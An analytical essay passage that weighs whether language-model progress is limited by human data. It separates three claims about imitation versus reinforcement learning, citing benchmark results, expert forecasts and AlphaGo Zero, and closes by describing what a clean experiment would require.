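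Silver and Sutton's statement of April 2025 probably meant that human data could contribute little more and that further progress would need experience. On that reading, they would expect the rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, since developers were adding RL throughout. If they meant instead that language models were about to level off in mathematics and coding, the same rise shows that they were badly wrong. They also predicted agents that become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports. The systems that now beat the best programmers fit this prediction in part. They practised by trial and error, but they began with human text, and their developers have not said how much each stage contributed.

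Forecasts from larger groups have also been too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts can be too cautious for many reasons, so this doesn't settle whether human data imposes a ceiling. It does mean that an expert's sense that models are about to level off is weak evidence that they will. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness, and the finding does little to support optimists' early dates for AGI.

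### Three claims that need separate scores

People on both sides often treat three claims as one. The first is that progress through imitation alone stalls. The closest thing to a large test of this was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its biggest effort to improve a model by scaling up next-token training. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o and 87.3 percent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason through RL. These results are evidence that imitation was the slower route in mathematics, but not that it had stopped working. GPT-4.5 had also received some RL from human feedback, so it did not test imitation alone.

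The second claim is that language models stall even with RL added. They have not stalled in mathematics and programming, as the contests and open problems of 2026 show. There is less evidence from other fields. The agents that failed to write an acceptable AI paper in 2026 are the sort of case that Sutton and LeCun would cite, and nobody yet knows whether more training will fix their judgement. Because Sutton exempts mathematics, his prediction must be judged on tasks like writing that paper.

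The third claim, that developers must abandon human data, has the least support. The best evidence for it is AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master, but Master was already superhuman despite starting from human games. No one has published a comparable result for general language tasks, and Javed's remark about pre-training shows that even Oak Lab doesn't insist on the claim.

### Why both sides can claim the result

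Developers never found out how far pure imitation could go. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, when Villalobos and colleagues still expected public text to last at least another year or two, and other companies soon trained their own reasoning models. People who believe in the ceiling can say that progress continued because developers stopped relying on human data. Skeptics can reply that most of the models' knowledge still came from people, and that RL drew out ability the models already had. The pass@k experiments on small models give some support to the skeptics' account.

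The two kinds of training are also getting harder to separate. For example, the system that outscored every student at the 2026 informatics olympiad imitated reasoning written by other models, which may themselves have learned through RL. New web text has the same problem because models write some of it. A developer who wanted to test imitation alone would have to use text from before about 2022 or filter model-written text out of newer data.

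A clean test would take two copies of a very large base model trained only on human text, give one more imitation training and the other RL with equal computing power, and compare both with a system that had never seen human text. DeepMind could run something like this for Go because a full training run took days. For a leading language model, a company would have to spend a lot of money on at least one version that it expected to be worse than the product it already sells.
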